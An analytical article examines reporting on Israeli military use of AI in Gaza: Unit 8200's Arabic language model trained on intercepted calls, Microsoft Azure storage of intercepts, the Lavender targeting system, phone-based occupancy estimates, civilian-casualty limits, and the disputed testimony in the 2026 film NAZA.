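In March 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was training a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Such a model learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next, and can then summarize documents or answer questions about them. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that Unit 8200's model existed, and one said it was trained on about 100 billion words of Arabic. Sayedoff had already described the project in public, so the basic claim does not depend on anonymous testimony.

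OpenAI had refused to let the unit run an OpenAI model on the army's closed network. After October 7, reservists who worked at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft brought the expertise the unit lacked. Even ordinary calls, such as one person telling another to come outside, were useful as training data because very little text on the internet is written in dialect.

The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, so it cannot have been used to mark anyone for the strikes of October 2023. The reporters could not establish whether the army had used it at all. Smaller language models were already in use, mostly in the West Bank, where sources said they were used to find people expressing anger at the occupation and led to more arrests. Commanders there could read intercepts in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's language centers for help, which is roughly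 what Sariel's book had predicted.

The IDF did not deny any of this. According to The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025), it declined to answer questions about the model and did not say how it keeps such systems from worsening errors and biases. It told The Jerusalem Post that it could not discuss "specific means and methods". In a statement to +972 Magazine, it referred to "a rigorous process led by professionals".

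The article's account of Lavender, including the 10 percent error rate, repeats the April 2024 report and adds no support to it. But Sayedoff also recalled that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, his colleagues imagined AI agents reading all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes to "predict who the next terrorist will be". He was describing early enthusiasm, not a working program, so his remark does not contradict the IDF's claim that it has no such system, but it shows that its intelligence officers had considered the idea.

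### Phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Sariel wanted to keep the calls of millions of people. In late 2021 he met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and won his support for a separate area within Azure, according to +972 Magazine. The magazine's August 2025 investigation, again with Local Call and the Guardian, drew on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked company documents. The documents suggest Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, or about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. The Associated Press had reviewed company data separately and reported a similar amount, 13,600 terabytes, for all the military's data on Microsoft servers a year earlier.

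Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, but none of them is reported as saying that it supplied data to Lavender. A link is plausible because Lavender reportedly scores people partly on their intercepted calls, but it could have drawn on calls stored elsewhere.

According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft said in May 2025 that an internal review had found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure to target or harm people. In August, Microsoft said it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians through its services. The IDF went further after the article appeared, saying Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

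On September 25, seven weeks after that denial, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting. The evidence concerned the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith (2025) also announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. The IDF's statement is hard to read as true unless "working with" was meant to exclude buying storage. The episode is a good reason to take Abraham's reporting seriously when the IDF rejects it outright. It gives less support to the details of the Lavender report, because Abraham could be right about the stored phone calls and still have a source who was wrong about the 20-second figure.

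Smith confirmed less than the Guardian and its partners had reported. Microsoft reviewed only its own business records, such as financial statements and emails, not the customer's files. Only the journalists' sources have said that those files held millions of civilians' calls. The Institute for Human Rights and Business says in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the first review found nothing partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least.

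The withdrawal probably did little to limit what Unit 8200 could know about people. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, military officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost none of it. The IDF also kept its access to other Microsoft products.

In June 2026, Microsoft announced that the outside inquiry, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, had ended. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported new controls on the company's work with national security agencies. These include stricter checks before it signs contracts and periodic reviews of customers in conflict zones, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. The technology site The Decoder noted that the inquiry's findings matched those of September 2025. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation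 Follow Up* confirms that neither the company nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files, so the inquiry could not establish whose calls they contained or whether any of those calls had raised someone's Lavender score.

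## Estimates and limits of civilian deaths

Even a correctly identified militant may be at home with a dozen other people. Before bombing the house, the IDF estimates how many civilians the strike will kill, and a commander decides whether that number is acceptable. The number who actually die can be very different. News reports often confuse the estimate, the limit and the actual death toll. A limit of 20, for instance, applies only to the estimate, so a strike expected to kill 20 civilians is within the limit even if it kills 30.

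### Counting people by their phones

Two people told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that software estimated the number of civilians in an area from drone footage and from phones connecting to cell towers. A soldier said his unit was ordered to use a simpler method for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that number by the district's usual population. A program displayed the result as a traffic light. It showed green at 25 percent or less, which was enough to pass a building to a commander for a decision.

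If 10,000 people normally live in a district and phone data suggest that 2,000 are still there, the estimated occupancy is 20 percent and the light is green. But the tower can't detect a phone that is off or out of power, and many children don't have one. If the count misses one in three of the people present, the district really holds 3,000 people, or 30 percent of its normal population, and the light should not be green.

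The soldier raised both problems himself. Analysts could partly correct for children without phones by assuming a certain number of people per phone, though the Post does not mention them doing this. Power cuts are harder to correct for because they can disconnect phones across a whole district at once. The errors for 50 buildings would then all run in the same direction instead of canceling out.

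A district average is also a poor guide to how many people are in any one building. If a district has 200 buildings with 50 residents each, 20 percent occupancy could mean 10 people in every building, or 40 full buildings and 160 empty ones. If the army struck buildings at random, the average would still give roughly the right total over many strikes. But if it waited for men to come home to their families, as Abraham's sources described, it was picking buildings that still had people in them, and the average would usually be too low.

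The threshold is also a percentage, so the number of people it represents depends on how many live in the building. A quarter of the residents is three people in a 12-person house and 50 in a 200-person apartment block. The soldier thought that calling residents to ask whether they were home, as the military might have done without AI, would have been slower but more accurate.

There is some documentary evidence that the IDF monitored districts in this way. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the IDF had posted online, apparently by mistake, and that seemed to come from its systems for monitoring evacuation (Human Rights Watch, 2024). This evidence doesn't depend on an anonymous witness, but it doesn't show how anyone used the data to approve a strike.

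Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that an interviewee in *NAZA* describes a more detailed tool. He recalls a map on which personnel could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm, along with information about the residents of particular apartments. The two accounts are compatible, because an army can know exactly who lives in a building and still have to guess who stayed. Multiplying a precise count of residents by a rough district average would give a number that looks much more reliable than it is.

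### How many deaths a commander could accept

The best evidence about the limits comes from a New York Times investigation published on December 26, 2024. Its seven reporters interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials, according to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. More than 25 of those interviewed had helped select or vet targets, according to the Australian outlet Country News. Even if these included all six of Abraham's sources, at least 19 were other people, though not all of them necessarily spoke about the limits.

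The Times found that immediately after the October 7 attack, the military authorized mid-ranking officers to order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The news site Nukta, citing Reuters, noted that this allowed them to target rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbors. According to The Jerusalem Post, in previous wars with Hamas the air force could generally strike only if it knew no civilians would die. Officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths and, rarely, ten. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake. The military later tightened some of the rules, but its tolerance for civilian deaths stayed higher than before the war.

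| Who gave the figure | Period | Junior militant | Senior militant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tal Mimran, former IDF legal adviser | 2014 | Not given | 1 |
| +972 and Local Call, November 2023 | After October 7, 2023 | Up to 20 | More than 100 |
| Breaking the Silence | Gaza war | About 15 | "Exponentially higher" |
| New York Times, December 2024 | After October 7, 2023 | Up to 20 | Not given |
| *NAZA* interviewee, as cited by the IDF | Gaza war | 20 | 200 |

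The figures of 15 and 20 do not seriously conflict, since Abraham's source B. recalled the limit moving up and down. Mimran's figure of one civilian is lower than the five or ten in the Times, perhaps because he meant the usual standard and the Times meant the most an officer could approve. By either account, the limit rose steeply after October 7.

The death tolls of individual strikes are consistent with a higher limit on civilian deaths. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a page about the Times investigation from the London-based monitoring group Airwars, cites 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as the group had documented in any comparable period anywhere. The tally cannot show how many deaths commanders expected or how many of the targets were junior militants.

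In October 2026, according to Ben Kimon, the IDF said that its binding directives "have never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, and gave the film's figures of 20 and 200 as examples. This statement and the Times's report could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. An officer who may approve up to 20 deaths still has to decide whether a particular target justifies them, so a limit of 20 need not mean automatic authorization. The IDF had already acknowledged to the Times that it changed its rules of engagement after October 7, while maintaining that it followed the law.

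How officers used the limit remains in dispute. International law requires them to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of each attack. If an officer only checked that an estimate was below 20, he did not weigh the two, regardless of the directive's wording.

### Where the 83 percent comes from

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, drew on a classified database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. The database lists 47,653 people the directorate considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the directorate had recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900. That was 16.8 percent of the about 53,000 total deaths the Gaza Health Ministry had reported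 by then, and the reporters counted the remaining 83.2 percent as civilians.

"At least 83 percent" is too strong, because the remainder includes every fighter the army killed but could not name, as well as people who fought without belonging to either group. The list may also be missing recent recruits, because it reportedly comes from the groups' own internal documents. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war. But the 83 percent figure could also be too low, because the Health Ministry may have missed tens of thousands of deaths.

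| Militants killed | Total deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 (certain only) | 53,000 | 86% |
| 8,900 (certain and probable) | 53,000 | 83% |
| 17,000 (earlier army estimate) | 53,000 | 68% |
| 23,000 (military sources, June 2025) | 53,000 | 57% |
| 8,900 | 83,000 (invented: 30,000 uncounted deaths) | 89% |

The ratio would fall to the two civilians per militant that an IDF spokesman claimed in December 2023 only if the army had killed almost as many unnamed militants as named ones. This is possible, but the larger official estimates came partly from commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" their units had killed, and intelligence sources told the reporters that these reports often counted civilians. Even by the estimate of 23,000 militants killed, most of the dead were civilians.

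The IDF confirmed that the database exists. In its first reply to +972 Magazine, in July 2025, it did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the IDF "rephrased" its answer and called the figures incorrect, but did not provide other figures. The reporters had only the totals, not the names or the intelligence behind them, so they could not check individual cases.

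The database covers deaths from every weapon over 19 months, including shootings by ground troops, so it does not measure Lavender's accuracy. It makes Lavender's reported peak of 37,000 names seem less excessive, because the army's own list of militants was longer. However, nobody has published a comparison of the two lists.

### What the soldiers in *NAZA* describe

*NAZA* premiered in Venice on September 10, 2026, and won an award there. On December 7, the Guardian made it free to watch online. Abraham and Szor present it as a film about orders and policies rather than about soldiers who broke the rules. Some of its testimony had already appeared in their earlier articles.

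Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reported for Reuters that officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system that used data from thousands of hacked phones to find targets. They say that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger an airstrike. If so, the words used to locate the father were also evidence that his child was probably with him.

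One officer told Abraham and Szor that in hundreds of cases he cleared a house for bombing knowing that a family was going about its life inside. He mentioned prayers, a television and a crying baby. A better occupancy formula would not have saved these people, because the army already knew they were there. The soldier who spoke to the Post also said that photos of people in their homes might include a target's relatives, and that commanders accepted that the relatives would die too.

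Screen Daily reported that the film also mentions a "15% error rate" that the army considered acceptable. This is higher than the 10 percent in the April 2024 investigation, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Abraham said that mistakes were not the main issue, because the army had killed civilians "in a calculated way, with full knowledge".

The directors go further and conclude that civilians were killed intentionally and that a militant's presence was often incidental. The testimony is much better evidence that officers knew civilians would die than that the army as a whole wanted them to. One officer said he understood the objective was "to destroy". That is evidence of intent, but it shows only how he understood his orders.

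The IDF objects that the film treats the army's estimates of civilian harm as a sign of indifference, when the law requires them. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, makes a similar argument and doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Making an estimate is not evidence of wrongdoing, but a commander who has read one cannot say that the deaths surprised him. Whether the strike was lawful depends on how he used the estimate.

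In testimony unrelated to AI, officers describe soldiers killing civilians who entered no-go zones, including near aid distribution centers, when residents did not know where the zones were. The IDF says its rules near the aid sites allowed soldiers to fire only at armed operatives or suspects who posed an immediate threat.

### The approval for 500 deaths

The film's most disputed claim comes from the interviewee who described the map of buildings. "There was approval for 500," he says, meaning a strike that the army expected to kill as many as 500 civilians. Ynet reported that on September 14 the IDF called this "completely false" and said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in which it expected anything near that number of deaths. The IDF added that nobody had credibly alleged a strike with such a toll.

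That last point is weaker than the denial, because an army can approve a strike and then cancel it, or kill fewer people than it expected. The two strikes that Airwars highlights neither confirm the claim nor rule it out. By Airwars's count, they killed up to 143 civilians in the Jabalia refugee camp in October 2023 and up to 150 in al-Mawasi in July 2024.

The IDF's longer reply, which i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) summarized, suggests how an honest witness could be wrong. He might have seen a preliminary estimate of the people in an area, made before planners added precautions such as warnings. The IDF also complained that the film gives no targets, dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. But the military had not seen a copy of the film when it replied, and relied on a representative who had attended a screening,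 press reports and the filmmakers' statements.

If the Guardian is right that some interviewees took part in final approval, the IDF's objection that they saw only early stages cannot apply to all of them. According to i24NEWS, the newspaper replied to the IDF that it had checked the interviewees' testimony against investigations of individual strikes, other confidential sources and leaked documents. But the reply, as reported, cites no document for the 500 figure, and a general assurance about 24 witnesses is weak support for the most extreme claim made by one of them. A dated strike order with an expected death toll would settle the matter. For now the claim is unproven and deserves much less confidence than the limit of 20.

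Official investigations make it harder to get such details, because the dates and places that would let outsiders check a soldier's story would also help investigators identify him. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced a review of the film in September, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Chief peruses investigation into 'NAZA' film, seeks Shin Bet support* reported that legal action against the directors was possible. Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks*, reported that the military was examining the testimony about Unit 8200 and whether the film used classified material. Netanyahu called for prosecutions in October.

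Three Israeli filmmakers have released a rebuttal, *NAZA: The Real Story*, with testimony from other soldiers. Moskowitz (2026) reports in *Netanyahu demands prosecution of 'NAZA' film participants over 'severe' security offenses* that the government's public diplomacy directorate gave the filmmakers certificates of appreciation. Soldiers who never saw a reckless approval can testify to what was normal in their own units, but they can't rule out reckless ones elsewhere.

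### The software or the rules?

A hypothetical example shows how much of the harm could have come from Lavender's mistakes. Suppose the army bombs 100 marked men at home, 90 of whom are militants, and each strike kills the man and five civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians. Sixty die because Lavender marked the wrong man (the ten men themselves and 50 bystanders), and the other 450 die in strikes on militants. Removing every wrongly marked man from the list would prevent 60 civilian deaths, while a rule that cut bystander deaths from five to one per strike would prevent 400.

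Five bystanders per militant is also roughly the ratio behind the 83 percent figure. An army could reach that ratio even if its software listed only militants, provided it accepted enough civilian deaths around each target.

The number of strikes also matters, and the software may have done more harm there. If analysts without Lavender had found only 20 of those men in the same time, the army would have killed about a fifth as many people under the same rules. The Post cites people who argue that automation enabled the higher tolerance for civilian deaths by making it easy to produce targets, including low-level militants. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who interviewed soldiers about the unit's use of AI, calculated that the IDF hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. Total deaths are the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths in each, so there is no single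 correct way to divide the blame between the software and the rules.

The timing suggests that Lavender did not cause the change in the rules. The Times dates the new limit to the hours after the October 7 attack, but Abraham's sources said the army gave sweeping permission to use Lavender's lists about two weeks later. Commanders also decided to bomb junior militants in their homes and to let analysts skip checks. Lavender probably made those decisions far deadlier by giving analysts more names than they could have found by hand.

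The IDF could test its claim that AI tools reduced collateral damage by comparing, for each strike, the deaths it expected with the deaths it later found. It says it assesses the aftermath of its strikes, but the Times found that it often failed to review civilian harm. i24NEWS reported that, as of December 7, 2026, the IDF had not released figures for the civilians and combatants killed in the strikes at issue in the film.
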